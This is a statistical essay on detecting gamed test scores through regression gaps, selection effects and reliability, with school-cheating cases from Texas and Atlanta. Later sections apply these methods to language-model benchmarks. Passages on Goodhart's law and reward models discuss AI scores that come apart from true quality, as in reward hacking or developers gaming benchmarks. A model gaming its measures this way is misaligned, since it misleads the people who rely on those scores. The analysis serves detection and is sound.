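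A program described in *Programs for building and applying regression equations using summary data* does the multiple regression from a table of correlations, averages and standard deviations. Such a table is hard to find. Crawford and Garthwaite note that published studies rarely give the correlations between every pair of measures, and that rounding correlations to two decimal places does more harm with several predictors than with one.

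### Mahalanobis distance and simple differences

Investigators sometimes use **Mahalanobis distance**, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, to look for unusual sets of scores. It measures how far a case lies from the average of the reference group on all the measures at once, allowing for their correlations. For two z-scores its square is

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2rxy + y^2}{1 - r^2} = y^2 + g^2.$$

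The right-hand form shows why the distance is a poor test for gaming. It adds the square of the companion score to the square of the standardised gap, so a school with an extreme companion score can have a large distance even if its gap is small. Squaring also removes the sign, so a target score far below expectation counts as much as one equally far above.

A simpler test subtracts one z-score from the other and skips the regression. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace it to Payne and Jones, who proposed it in 1957. The difference $x - y$ has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of $2 - 2r$, so the test statistic is

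$$\frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}.$$

The table gives all three results for five invented schools, with a correlation of 0.8.

| Mathematics (target) | English (companion) | Standardised gap | Payne and Jones | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 3.95 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −3.17 | −3.95 | 4.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 4.22 |
| −1 | −3 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.80 |

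The school with excellent English and ordinary mathematics has the same Mahalanobis distance as the one with excellent mathematics and ordinary English, but only the second is a plausible suspect if schools are rewarded just for mathematics. The school that scores 4 in both subjects is almost as distant, although there is no gap between its two scores.

Mahalanobis distance is more useful when investigators don't know which score someone may have gamed, or when they want to find data-entry errors of any kind. But it gives weaker evidence about any particular score. With two normally distributed measures, about 1 honest school in 13,500 would reach a distance of 4.36, compared with 1 in 130,000 for the corresponding standardised gap.

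Payne and Jones's test is closer to what an investigator of gaming needs because it keeps the sign of the difference. Its weakness is that it uses the companion score as the expected score. Schools that score −3 in English average −2.4 in mathematics, so a mathematics score of −1 is less surprising than the simple difference suggests. High scores have the opposite problem. A school that scores 4 in both subjects has a difference of zero, even though it has done somewhat better in mathematics than most schools that score 4 in English.

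The simple difference shows how unusual the difference between a school's target and companion scores is among all schools. When only the target score is under suspicion, the relevant test is the standardised gap, which shows how unusual that score is among schools with the same companion score.

### Small reference groups

The formulas so far treat the correlation and the spread as known. An investigator with results from 20 schools can only estimate them, and an estimate of the spread from a small sample is more likely to be too low than too high. When it is too low, gaps look more unusual than they are.

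The remedy that Crawford and Howell popularised in neuropsychology in 1998 treats the single case as a sample of one. It widens the spread to allow for errors in the estimates, and it uses the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution when the sample is small. Crawford and Garthwaite give the version for predicted scores. With $n$ reference schools, and z-scores based on standard deviations that divide by $n-1$ (the usual practice for samples), the spread for a new case becomes

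$$\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-2}}\;\times\;\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{y^2}{n-1}}.$$

The $1/n$ allows for error in the estimated average, and the last term allows for error in the slope. An error in the slope affects the prediction more when the companion score is further from the average, so the last term grows with that distance.

With 20 reference schools, the standardised gap for the school with ordinary English, whose raw gap is 2.6, is 4.09, only slightly below 4.33. But under the t-distribution, about 1 school in 2,900 would have a gap that large, rather than 1 in 130,000. For the school with an English score of 2.5, the standardised gap falls from 1.67 to 1.38, and the proportion rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 11. With 200 reference schools, the standardised gap of 4.33 would fall only to 4.31.

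Small groups cause more trouble for simple differences, because both scores have to be standardised with estimated averages and spreads. If a sample understates one test's standard deviation by a tenth, a school that is really 3 standard deviations above average will appear to be 3.33 above. Rittmo and McIntosh describe a revised difference test that keeps false alarms close to the intended 5 percent even with five controls. In simulations of cases with no real discrepancy, however, its false alarm rate began to climb once a case was more than two standard deviations from average on both measures, and reached nearly 35 percent at eight. The test is therefore particularly likely to flag a school falsely if it is outstanding in everything.

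Investigators should leave a suspected school out of its reference group. In a group of ten that includes the school, its z-score can't exceed 3, however extreme its score, because that score also inflates the standard deviation.

### Why high correlation has a cost

A high correlation between the scores makes an exploit easier to see, but it also means that chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining gaps, because subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the random error in either. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on psychological experiments, makes the general point that when a subtraction removes differences between people, measurement error tends to make up a larger share of what is left.

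Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the formula for two tests with equal spread. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the tests and $r_{xy}$ is their correlation, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{r_{xx} + r_{yy} - 2r_{xy}}{2 - 2r_{xy}}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference. The two tests contribute error variances of $1 - r_{xx}$ and $1 - r_{yy}$, and subtracting these from the denominator leaves the numerator, which is the variance due to real differences. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of the difference is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Half of the variation in the difference is then error, even though both tests are reliable. The reliability of the difference would be 0.8 if the correlation were 0.5, and zero if it were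 0.9.

The standardised gap does slightly better, because it subtracts only $r$ times the companion score and so brings in less of the companion's error. The same reasoning gives it a reliability of

$$\frac{r_{xx} + r_{xy}^2\, r_{yy} - 2r_{xy}^2}{1 - r_{xy}^2},$$

which is 0.54 for the same two tests.

In real data, gaps between scores can be much less reliable. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* (Khng and Lee, 2014) reports results from 178 pupils in Singapore who pressed a key to show how many symbols were on a screen. In some trials the symbols were misleading digits, such as three 2s. The average reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. Measures of how much the misleading digits slowed each pupil down, calculated both as simple differences and as gaps from a regression, had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25.

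A lower correlation avoids the problem. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* reports on people who twice completed a questionnaire about rumination (dwelling on negative thoughts). The two sets of scores had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.55, and the gaps from the regression had a reliability of 0.90, the same figure the formula above gives.

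A very large gap can be informative even though gaps in general are unreliable. Reliability describes the variation within the reference group, and it can be low just because honest schools have similar profiles. In the example with two tests of reliability 0.9, luck alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.4, so luck would hardly ever produce a gap of 2.6.

Low reliability matters more for ordinary gaps. If a typical school's mathematics score is one standard deviation above expectation, the best guess is that only about half of that gap would appear on a new pair of tests. A ranking of schools by gap would therefore change a lot from year to year, and most schools in its upper part would not deserve an inquiry. Averaging two years of results on both tests halves the error variance and raises the reliability of the simple difference from 0.5 to 0.67. This helps detect gaming only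 if it happened in both years.

An investigator needs the reliability of each test and the correlation between the tests to make these calculations. Mohiyeddini complains that most published evaluations based on difference scores report neither.

### What breaks the calculation

The most useful check is a plot of the reference schools' gaps against their companion scores. If the straight-line calculation is sound, the points form a level band of constant width around zero. Summary statistics cannot show this, a limitation Crawford and Garthwaite acknowledge. They add that curves and uneven scatter don't seem to be very common when both measures are standardised psychological tests. These problems are more likely with percentages of pupils above a pass mark, because percentages can't go above 100.

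**Curved relations.** If the real relation bends upwards, the plotted gaps form a U and are mostly positive at both ends. Suppose schools with an English score of 2.5 average 2.6 in mathematics, but the straight line predicts 2.0. A typical school at that level then has a standardised gap of 1.0. Investigators can fit a curve instead, as ConStat does when testing language-model benchmarks for contamination. If enough schools have companion scores close to the suspect's, investigators can also compare it only with those schools.

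A related problem arises when the band widens from one end to the other, because the overall spread then understates the spread among schools at the wide end. If the spread among schools like the suspect were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the standardised gap would fall from 4.33 to 2.89. Crawford and Garthwaite mention transforming the target score as a remedy, for example by taking logarithms. Another option is to estimate the spread from similar schools.

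When a test has a ceiling, schools cluster at or near the highest possible score. A ceiling on the target test hides gaming because a false score can't rise above the maximum, while a ceiling on the companion test makes honest schools look suspicious. Suppose the companion test is English and it cannot register a z-score above 1.5. A school that would otherwise have scored 2.5 in English gets 1.5, which lowers its expected mathematics score from 2.0 to 1.2. If the school scores 3 in mathematics, its standardised gap is 3.0 instead of 1.67.

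When scores have reached their maximum, the best solution is to use a measure with more room at the top. At Wilbur Elementary, the share of students scoring "proficient" or better had reached its limit, but the share scoring "advanced" could still have risen. Average marks usually have more room than either. If no such measure exists, censored regression can help because it treats a maximum score as "at least this high".

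The calculation treats the reference group's gaps as normal, so gaming within that group makes other gamed scores look less unusual. Suppose a tenth of the reference schools had each inflated their mathematics scores by two standard deviations, regardless of their English scores. The expected mathematics score would rise by 0.2 at every level of English, and the spread around it would grow from 0.6 to 0.85. The school with 3 in mathematics and 0.5 in English, on the original scale, would then have a standardised gap of 2.83 instead of 4.33.

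The warning sign is a lopsided distribution, with more large positive gaps than large negative ones. It isn't conclusive, because a few specialist mathematics schools would produce the same pattern. Medians are less sensitive to a minority of gamers than averages are, so an investigator can subtract the median gap from a school's gap and divide the result by 1.48 times the median distance from that median. The factor of 1.48 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation for normal data. In this example, the method brings the standardised gap back up to about 3.7.

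Neither averages nor medians help if every school games by the same amount, because the comparison removes anything all the schools share. The investigator then needs a reference group that did not face the incentive. For Chicago, this could be the city's own schools before the penalties of 1996, as long as the tests had not changed.

**An ordinary gap can look unusual if the reference group is unlike the case.** Crawford and Garthwaite give an invented example of a 65-year-old with suspected early Alzheimer's disease. He scores 21 on a test of semantic fluency, which involves naming things in a category, and 11 five months later. An equation built from 45 healthy older people predicts a second score of 29.29, and only an estimated 2.87 percent of healthy people with his first score would fall further below the prediction (95 percent interval 0.27 to 9.88 percent). An equation built from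 50 patients with early Alzheimer's predicts 15.44, and an estimated 29.9 percent of such patients would fall further below it.

Both comparisons are correct, because the healthy group shows whether something is wrong and the patient group shows whether the decline is typical of the disease. Investigators of gaming need the equivalent of the healthy group, which is a set of honest schools that otherwise resemble the suspected one. A selective mathematics school will stand out among ordinary schools even if nobody has touched its answer sheets. If the comparison schools have also altered their answer sheets, a school that did so will look ordinary.

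If few reference schools have companion scores near the suspect's, the group is a poor match and the expected score is an extrapolation. A group can also be a poor match when the companion scores overlap, if one type of school lies mostly above the regression line and another mostly below it. The investigator can then add school type to the regression or use a separate reference group for each type. A narrower group is a better match but gives less certain estimates, so the small-sample correction matters more. Choosing the group before calculating the gap also helps, since someone who tries several groups can usually make the school look either guilty or innocent.

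## Allowing for chance, selection and regression to the mean

The figure of 1 in 130,000 for a standardised gap of 4.33 applies to a school picked at random. Investigators usually look at a school because its score is extreme, or search thousands of scores for the strangest ones, and both methods turn up honest schools with large gaps.

### Regression to the mean

As before, we split a school's z-scores in mathematics and English into a shared part and a part specific to each test. The specific part here includes luck. If the correlation between the scores is 0.8, the shared part accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score. A school that scores 3 in mathematics gets, on average, 2.4 from the shared part and 0.6 from the specific part.

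The school's English score contains the same 2.4. It also has a part specific to English, which averages zero because nobody picked the school for it. The expected English score is therefore 2.4, even though nobody has cheated. If the correlation is only 0.5, each part of the mathematics score averages 1.5, and so does the English score.

This is regression to the mean, which comes from how the schools were picked, not from anything lowering their English scores. Picking schools for high mathematics scores favours those where the part of the score specific to mathematics happened to be high. If schools were picked for high English scores instead, their mathematics scores would look ordinary in the same way.

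The correlation between two scores therefore strongly affects how suspicious it looks when one is extreme and the other is ordinary. The table gives the results for a school that scores 3 in mathematics and 0.7 in English.

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected English score | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Usual spread around it | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Shortfall of the actual score, in spreads | 2.8 | 0.9 |
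| Honest schools with a shortfall at least as large | 1 in 430 | 1 in 6 |

The same school rarely tops two rankings. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, about 43 percent of the schools more than 2 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics are also that far above it in English. At 3 standard deviations, the proportion is only 28 percent, or 6 percent if the correlation is 0.5. For any correlation below 1, the proportion keeps falling towards zero as the threshold rises. So it is normal for the best mathematics school in a state to be some way down the English ranking.

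### Which score to predict

The standardised gap of 4.33, for the school with 3 in mathematics and 0.5 in English at a correlation of 0.8, comes from predicting the target from the companion. An investigator can also predict in the other direction. The expected English score for a school with 3 in mathematics is 2.4, so the actual score is

$$\frac{2.4 - 0.5}{0.6} = 3.17$$

spreads too low. The two results differ because they answer different questions:

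- 4.33 shows how unusual a mathematics score of 3 is among schools that score 0.5 in English (about 1 in 130,000).
- 3.17 shows how unusual such a low English score is among schools that score 3 in mathematics (about 1 in 1,300).

If the school attracted attention by coming top in mathematics, the second question is the right one, because selection alone produces a gap in the first calculation. Honest schools that score 3 in mathematics average 2.4 in English, which predicts a mathematics score of 1.92. Their average standardised gap is therefore 1.8, and it would be 2.6 if the correlation were 0.5. A state's top school in mathematics will nearly always have a positive gap.

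The second calculation takes the mathematics score as given, which discards some evidence of gaming, because only about 1 honest school in 740 scores above 3 and gaming raises target scores. An investigator who calculates the gap for every school in the state can keep that evidence by using the first calculation, but then has to correct for the number of schools. The first calculation also suits a school that came to notice for an unrelated reason, such as a complaint, as long as the high score did not prompt the complaint.

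### Searching many scores

If 1,000 honest schools each have 10 metrics, a search covers 10,000 standardised gaps. About 1 in 740 normally distributed gaps is above 3, so the search will find about 13.5 such gaps by chance, and a reporter could write a convincing story about any of the schools that have one.

One remedy is a higher threshold. At 3.7, chance produces about one flag in the whole search, and at 4.4 the chance of any flag is about 5 percent. Even a gap as large as 4.33 would turn up by chance in about one search in thirteen. Heavier tails would produce more flags. If the gaps followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same spread, about 59 of the 10,000 would exceed 3.

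The number of flags can also be evidence in itself. If the normal curve is right and a search produces 40 gaps above 3, chance probably accounts for only a third of them, but the count can't be used to tell which schools are in that third.

Small classes cause a further problem because the average of a few pupils varies more than the average of many. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. By chance alone, the average of a class of 16 then has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average of a group of 100 has one of 4. An investigator who flags every average more than 15 points above expectation will flag about 1 small class in 15 by chance, but only 1 large group in 11,000. Nearly every entry on the list will be a small class, as it would be on a list of the worst results. Dividing each average's distance from expectation by the standard deviation for classes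 of that size largely solves the problem.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

So far, extreme scores have mostly reflected real performance. The school that scored 3 in mathematics kept most of its lead in English because both parts of its score were normally distributed. With other error distributions, an extreme score can be almost entirely error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a score as true quality plus independent error and ask how strongly score and quality remain correlated among the top scorers. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the overall correlation is 0.9, their model gives about 0.54 among the top 1 percent and 0.36 among the top one in a million. Average quality still rises with the score, so cases that score 3 have an average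 quality of 2.7.

The result changes if the error follows a power law, which makes very large errors far more common than a normal curve does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among top scorers then becomes negative if quality is limited to a fixed range. A poor case needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high threshold. Under a power law, errors above a high value tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that value, so poor cases that reach the threshold overshoot it by more and make up a disproportionate share of the highest scores. As selection becomes stricter, average quality first rises and then falls back to what it would be with no selection.

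The opposite happens if quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and quality among top scorers then approaches 1, so an extreme score is excellent evidence of extreme quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for the average quality of cases that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to that of the whole population. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. The results differ because when two independent amounts add up to something huge and one is heavy-tailed, the sum is usually huge because the heavy-tailed amount is.

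Suppose, for example, that true quality has a standard deviation of 1, luck has one of 0.5, and 1 percent of schools, whatever their quality, add 3 to their scores by altering answer sheets. These schools would make up about 18 percent of those scoring above 2 and about 92 percent of those scoring above 4. The combined error from luck and cheating behaves like a heavy-tailed error over the range of scores that schools get, though it isn't heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense.

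The assumption that error is independent of quality is a strong one, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, only cases within one standard deviation of average quality have any error, and that error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extreme scores then come from ordinary cases, even though the error is light-tailed. Gaming could easily work like this, since a school that would come top anyway has little reason to cheat. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives another example, in which the size of the error depends on quality and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster as the score rises.

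Which kind of error occurs is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score language models' answers, and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They add that they could not search every possible answer, so rarer and much larger errors may exist.

When the target score's error is heavy-tailed, the expected companion score for a very extreme target falls back towards average instead of equalling the correlation times the target score. An ordinary companion score is then a good sign that the target score is mostly error, but that error could as easily be a data-entry mistake as an altered answer sheet.

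### The Dallas Morning News, 2004

Two American newspapers have searched for cheating in this way on a large scale. The first search covered the Texas Assessment of Knowledge and Skills (TAKS), which had replaced the TAAS. Benton and Hacker's *Cheating may be pervasive*, a Dallas Morning News story of December 2004, describes an analysis of about 7,700 schools. The newspaper used regression to predict a school's average score for each grade and test from its scores in other grades and on other tests.

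More than 200 schools had at least one average more than three standard deviations from the prediction, and 41 had one more than four away. Chance could explain many of the schools in the first group. If each school had six averages, the newspaper made about 46,000 comparisons, and normally distributed gaps would put about 125 of them beyond three standard deviations in either direction. Only about three would be beyond four, so the 41 schools are much harder to attribute to chance. However, the article mentions no adjustment for class size, and small classes or heavy tails would raise both expected numbers.

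The most extreme results were at Sanderson Elementary in Houston and Harrell Budd Elementary in Dallas. Sanderson's fourth-graders ranked 3,173rd of 3,227 schools in mathematics, while its fifth-graders ranked first, leading the second school by as much as that school led the 116th. Eight weeks earlier, the same fifth-graders had scored below the national average on the Stanford Achievement Test. At Budd, the third grade was in the bottom 4 percent in reading and the fourth grade had the second-highest score in the state.

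Regression to the mean can't explain such results. With a correlation of 0.8, a score related to a top score should be well above average, but the related scores at these schools were near the bottom. Inquiries later confirmed cheating at both schools. Two Sanderson teachers had helped pupils on the mathematics test, according to Education Week (2005), and the Dallas Independent School District's *DISD Clears 34 Schools; Action Taken to Terminate Teachers* (2005) reports that four teachers at Budd had broken the testing rules.

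The inquiries confirmed far fewer of the other suspicions. *Houston Inspector Finds Cheating on State Tests* (Manzo, 2005) reports that a four-month investigation in Houston found cheating at three more schools and "irregularities" at seven, and cleared 12. Dallas cleared 34 of the 35 schools the newspaper had named. Together, the two districts confirmed cheating at 5 of 58 schools.

The newspaper had begun its analysis after questions about a third district, Wilmer-Hutchins, a small one near Dallas where one school had the state's highest third-grade reading scores. Benton's *Analysis suggests cheating on TAKS* reports that state investigators found evidence that two-thirds of the district's elementary teachers had helped pupils improperly, which the screen could not have shown.

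The remaining 53 schools in Houston and Dallas may not have been honest. The Dallas district was investigating itself, and it cleared the 34 schools by statistical analysis, whereas at Budd it interviewed 37 pupils. A later episode shows that a clearance can mean little. The test-security firm Caveon compiled a separate list of about 700 Texas schools from the 2005 tests, and the state soon cleared 691 of them. Benton reports in *FW school cheated, state says* that in more than 90 percent of cases the state's investigation consisted only of a questionnaire to school officials.

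The state's education commissioner objected to the newspaper's use of average scale scores. *Texas Takes Aim at Tainted Testing Program* (Manzo, 2005) reports her view that passing rates might measure a school's performance more accurately. Passing rates are probably worse for identifying suspicious scores, because they reach their ceiling sooner. Benton and Hacker themselves raise a better objection, which is that new attendance boundaries or a new public housing development can change which pupils attend a school within a year.

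### The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2012

The second search, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Cheating our children* (2012), covered about 69,000 schools across the country. It followed the newspaper's earlier reporting on Atlanta, where the state had confirmed widespread cheating. Because of privacy rules, the reporters couldn't get individual pupils' scores, so they used averages. They compared, for example, a school's fourth-graders in one year with its fifth-graders the next, and treated them as the same class. The main dispute over the search became changes in which pupils were in each class.

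The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used a regression for each state, grade and year to predict a class's average from the previous year's average, and flagged any rise or fall with a probability below 0.05. That threshold is loose enough to flag about 1 honest class in 20. In Ohio, about 5 percent of classes were flagged statewide, which is what chance alone would produce.

The newspaper therefore calculated the probability that each district would have so many flags by chance, given its number of classes and the statewide rate. Of the 3,125 largest districts, 196 had a probability below 1 in 1,000, and 33 had a probability below one in a million. If the newspaper had tested each district once, chance would have put about three in the first group and almost certainly none in the second.

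So the number of comparisons does not explain the results. But the odds are accurate only if flags within a district are independent, and a single event can affect many classes at once. In an article for the Ohio Education Association, education professor Gary Miron pointed to Houston, where many families had moved after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the first year the analysis covered.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported 233 questionable classes in Atlanta from 2005 to 2009, compared with an expected 65. This is weak support for the method, because the reporters already knew the pattern in Atlanta when they designed the method. Education Writers Association's *AJC takes its cheating show on the road to mixed reviews* quotes the newspaper as saying that the confirmed cheating there had guided its approach.

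To deal with small classes, the newspaper dropped groups of fewer than 10 pupils and weighted the regressions by class size. The weighting assumes that the variance of a class's average is inversely proportional to its size. But a good teacher or a new textbook can raise a large class as much as a small one, so the weighting probably overcorrects and makes large classes look more unusual than they are. The newspaper also says that its use of the t-distribution allows for small classes, but in an ordinary regression that distribution depends on the number of classes in the model, not on the number of pupils in each class.

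Critics focused on pupil turnover. If many children leave a school between tests, one year's fourth grade and the next year's fifth grade are partly different children. Dallas officials told the Dallas Observer (*DISD and a whole lot of other school districts not buying cheating*) that the method would probably overestimate the number of schools involved in cheating. Samuels (2012) reported in *Districts Push Back Over Cheating Probe* that Houston complained the screen had flagged an alternative school with short-term placements and two "overflow" schools for pupils from crowded campuses. Miron thought that most of the flagged schools had probably not cheated.

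The newspaper replied that high turnover is common in poor urban districts, and that many such districts had few flagged classes. In Cleveland, more than 30 percent of pupils changed schools, but the screen flagged only 4 percent of classes. The newspaper had also removed classes whose size changed by more than 25 percent. Jaxk Reeves, a statistician who had reviewed the analysis, then compared entirely different pupils, such as a school's third-graders in 2009 and in 2010. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one year's scores still predicted the next year's well.

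These replies show that turnover doesn't usually cause large changes, because the new pupils tend to resemble the old ones, but they don't rule out exceptions. The screen picks out exceptions, and an overflow school is the kind of place where the new pupils might be different. The size limit doesn't help much, since a school can replace half its pupils and keep the same number.

The Nashville school district found a simpler problem, which was that the data averaged scores from two different scales. Some pupils in special education took a modified test scored from 200 to 400, while other pupils were scored from 600 to 900. The district said that this and similar problems had made one middle school's figure 48 points too low. If typical scores were near the middle of each range, about one pupil in ten taking the modified test would be enough to cause an error that size. The newspaper later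 removed the school from its online story.

The editors said they had never claimed to have proof, and that suspicious scores were a reason to investigate further. Officials in Houston, Baltimore and Mobile County, Alabama, said they would use the analysis, while Nashville officials said they did not intend to investigate. Most districts never held an inquiry like the ones in Texas, so there is no good estimate of how many of the 2012 flags were correct.

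### When high scores fall again

The Atlanta newspaper also treated a sharp rise in scores followed by a sharp fall as a sign that the pupils never learned the material. But the scores of a class picked for a sharp rise will usually fall back anyway, because the good luck that helped produce the rise is unlikely to return.

Suppose luck accounts for 20 percent of the variance in class averages, and a class whose ability does not change scores 0 one year and 1.5 the next. About 9 honest classes in 1,000 would rise by at least that much through luck. The best estimate of the class's score in the third year is 0.67, so it should lose more than half of its gain even without cheating. If cheating produced the whole gain and nobody cheats on the third test, the best estimate is 0. Results vary so much around both estimates that a fall back to 0 is only about twice as likely if cheating produced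 the gain as if luck did.

A much larger fall is better evidence. In 2003 the fifth-graders at Wesley Elementary in Houston were in the top 10 percent of the state in reading. A year later, as sixth-graders at another school, they were in the bottom 10 percent. If the correlation between years is 0.8, the second result is at least 3.8 spreads below the expected score. That rules out ordinary luck, but the newspaper had only averages for whole grades, so the sixth-grade score may include other pupils.

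Timing can help separate cheating from luck. At Fort Worthington Elementary in Baltimore, every class made improbable gains in 2008, and scores stayed high for two more years, falling only after the district detected cheating. If the gains had been luck, scores should have dropped immediately after the first year, so the delay is evidence against chance. With independent monitors in all Baltimore schools, scores also fell dramatically in the suspected schools while they continued to rise elsewhere.

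How officials chose the school also matters. The Dallas Morning News' *Tools may stem cheating* describes Alta Mesa Elementary in Wilmer-Hutchins, one of 33 schools that Texas identified in 1999 because they had unusually many erasures for three years in a row. When the state sent monitors the following year, the passing rate dropped by 40 percentage points. Because officials had picked Alta Mesa for its erasures rather than its passing rate, regression to the mean should have been much weaker than in a school at the top of a ranking. When officials pick classes for high scores, they need a comparison group picked the same way. Jacob and Levitt used such a group to separate luck from cheating in the Chicago retests.

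## Telling gaming from genuine specialisation

Some gaps between scores remain after correcting for chance and selection. A school that teaches mathematics superbly and English adequately will have a gap every year, on every version of the test, even if nobody cheats.

### Two causes of the same gap

Charles Spearman noticed in the early 1900s that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained each test score as a combination of a general ability, which all the tests share, and a skill specific to that test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes the correlations between abilities, not just how many abilities someone has. The paper applies the idea to AI by treating 14 benchmarks as the tests and 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as the people taking them.

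The earlier breakdown of a score adds luck, $E$, and the contribution of a possible exploit, $X$, to Spearman's two parts. Testing a school several times and averaging the results shrinks $E$ but leaves the specific skill, $S$, unchanged. It also leaves $X$ unchanged if someone repeats the exploit each time.

The table shows two invented schools with no luck in either score and, as before, a correlation of 0.8 between the subjects.

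| | Specialist school | Gaming school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared ability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Specific skill in mathematics | 2.5 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics score | 3 | 3 |
| English score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standardised gap | 4.33 | 4.33 |

Any statistic calculated from these two scores will be the same for both schools. A larger gap doesn't help either, unless gaming tends to produce larger gaps than specialisation does. Suppose a state has 20 specialist mathematics schools and 10 schools that alter answer sheets, and half of each group have a standardised gap above 4. If chance produces no other gaps that large, a third of the schools above 4 have cheated, which is the same proportion as among the 30 schools overall. A gap above 4 therefore shows that a school belongs to one of these two groups, but not which one.

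So it matters how common large specific skills are, and how large they get.

### Uneven profiles in honest people

Neuropsychologists have useful data on this because they give healthy volunteers many tests to learn what a normal set of scores looks like. The volunteers have no obvious reason to game the tests.

*Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* reports on people who took six tests of executive function, which covers skills such as planning. Their highest and lowest scores were at least one standard deviation apart in 96 percent of cases and at least two apart in 52 percent. Fifty-three percent of people had at least one score more than one standard deviation below average, and 8 percent had at least one more than two below.

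Most of this unevenness is what we should expect from six loosely related tests, even without unusual talents or weaknesses. If six normally distributed scores all had a correlation of one third with each other, 95 percent of people would have a spread of at least one standard deviation, and 51 percent a spread of at least two. About 51 percent would have a score more than one standard deviation below average, and 11 percent would have a score more than two below. These figures are close to the real ones.

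The rates depend heavily on the correlation, though. With a correlation of 0.8, only about 2 percent of people would have a spread of two standard deviations or more. The 52 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to school averages in mathematics and English, which are usually much more closely related.

*Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* reports that healthy people of all ages commonly get low scores when they take many tests. A looser cut-off finds more people with a real impairment but also mislabels more healthy ones. To address this, the paper charts how often healthy people get low scores at each of six cut-offs, so that a clinician can compare a patient's results. Someone investigating schools could similarly count how many honest schools have a gap of a given size in at least one subject.

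The shape of a profile can also be informative. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examines how 327 healthy adults' scores on 30 measures were spread around each person's own average. Nobody had an abnormally lopsided spread, and between 3 and 5 percent, depending on how the researchers adjusted the scores, had a spread with noticeably heavy tails. In a normal distribution, the highest of 30 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. A wide spread of scores is therefore ordinary, but 29 similar scores with one far above them would be unusual.

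These volunteers presumably hadn't spent years practising one of the tests, so the figures show how uneven people's scores are without special training. The figures are therefore a poor guide to a calculus class or a language model trained for a particular kind of task.

### Uneven profiles in language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If these rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, scores spread around their predicted values by 0.61 standard deviations when the prediction uses a benchmark from the same category, and by 0.73 when it uses one from another category. A closely related benchmark is therefore only modestly better at predicting the target score than a less related one.

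These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes, so benchmarks that cover many years of models show higher correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.68 across several years, and models from a single year have half the standard deviation in general ability but vary just as much in everything else. The correlation among that year's models would then be about 0.35.

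Models of the same generation often rank differently on different benchmarks. In OpenAI's comparison table of September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads on some benchmarks but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, when the models may use tools. A difference like that gives little reason to suspect either company of gaming.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looked for patterns behind the correlations, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum, or component, captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30,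 so it looks like a general factor.

The second component separated models by the type of task they did relatively well on. Its largest positive weights were on four benchmarks of agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks such as operating a computer. Its largest negative weights were on two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

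This second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using the five most similar models. This may make the scores look more orderly than they are and exaggerate the general factor.

If the second component is real, specialisation is a good explanation for it. Anthropic had openly concentrated on agentic coding, and the pattern covers several separate benchmarks. Training a model on the answers to one of them would have raised that score but not the others. An investigator could add the second component to the regression, so that a model that is good at agentic tasks in general gets a higher expected score on a new agentic benchmark. But if a developer had gamed the whole group of benchmarks, this adjustment would hide the gaming.

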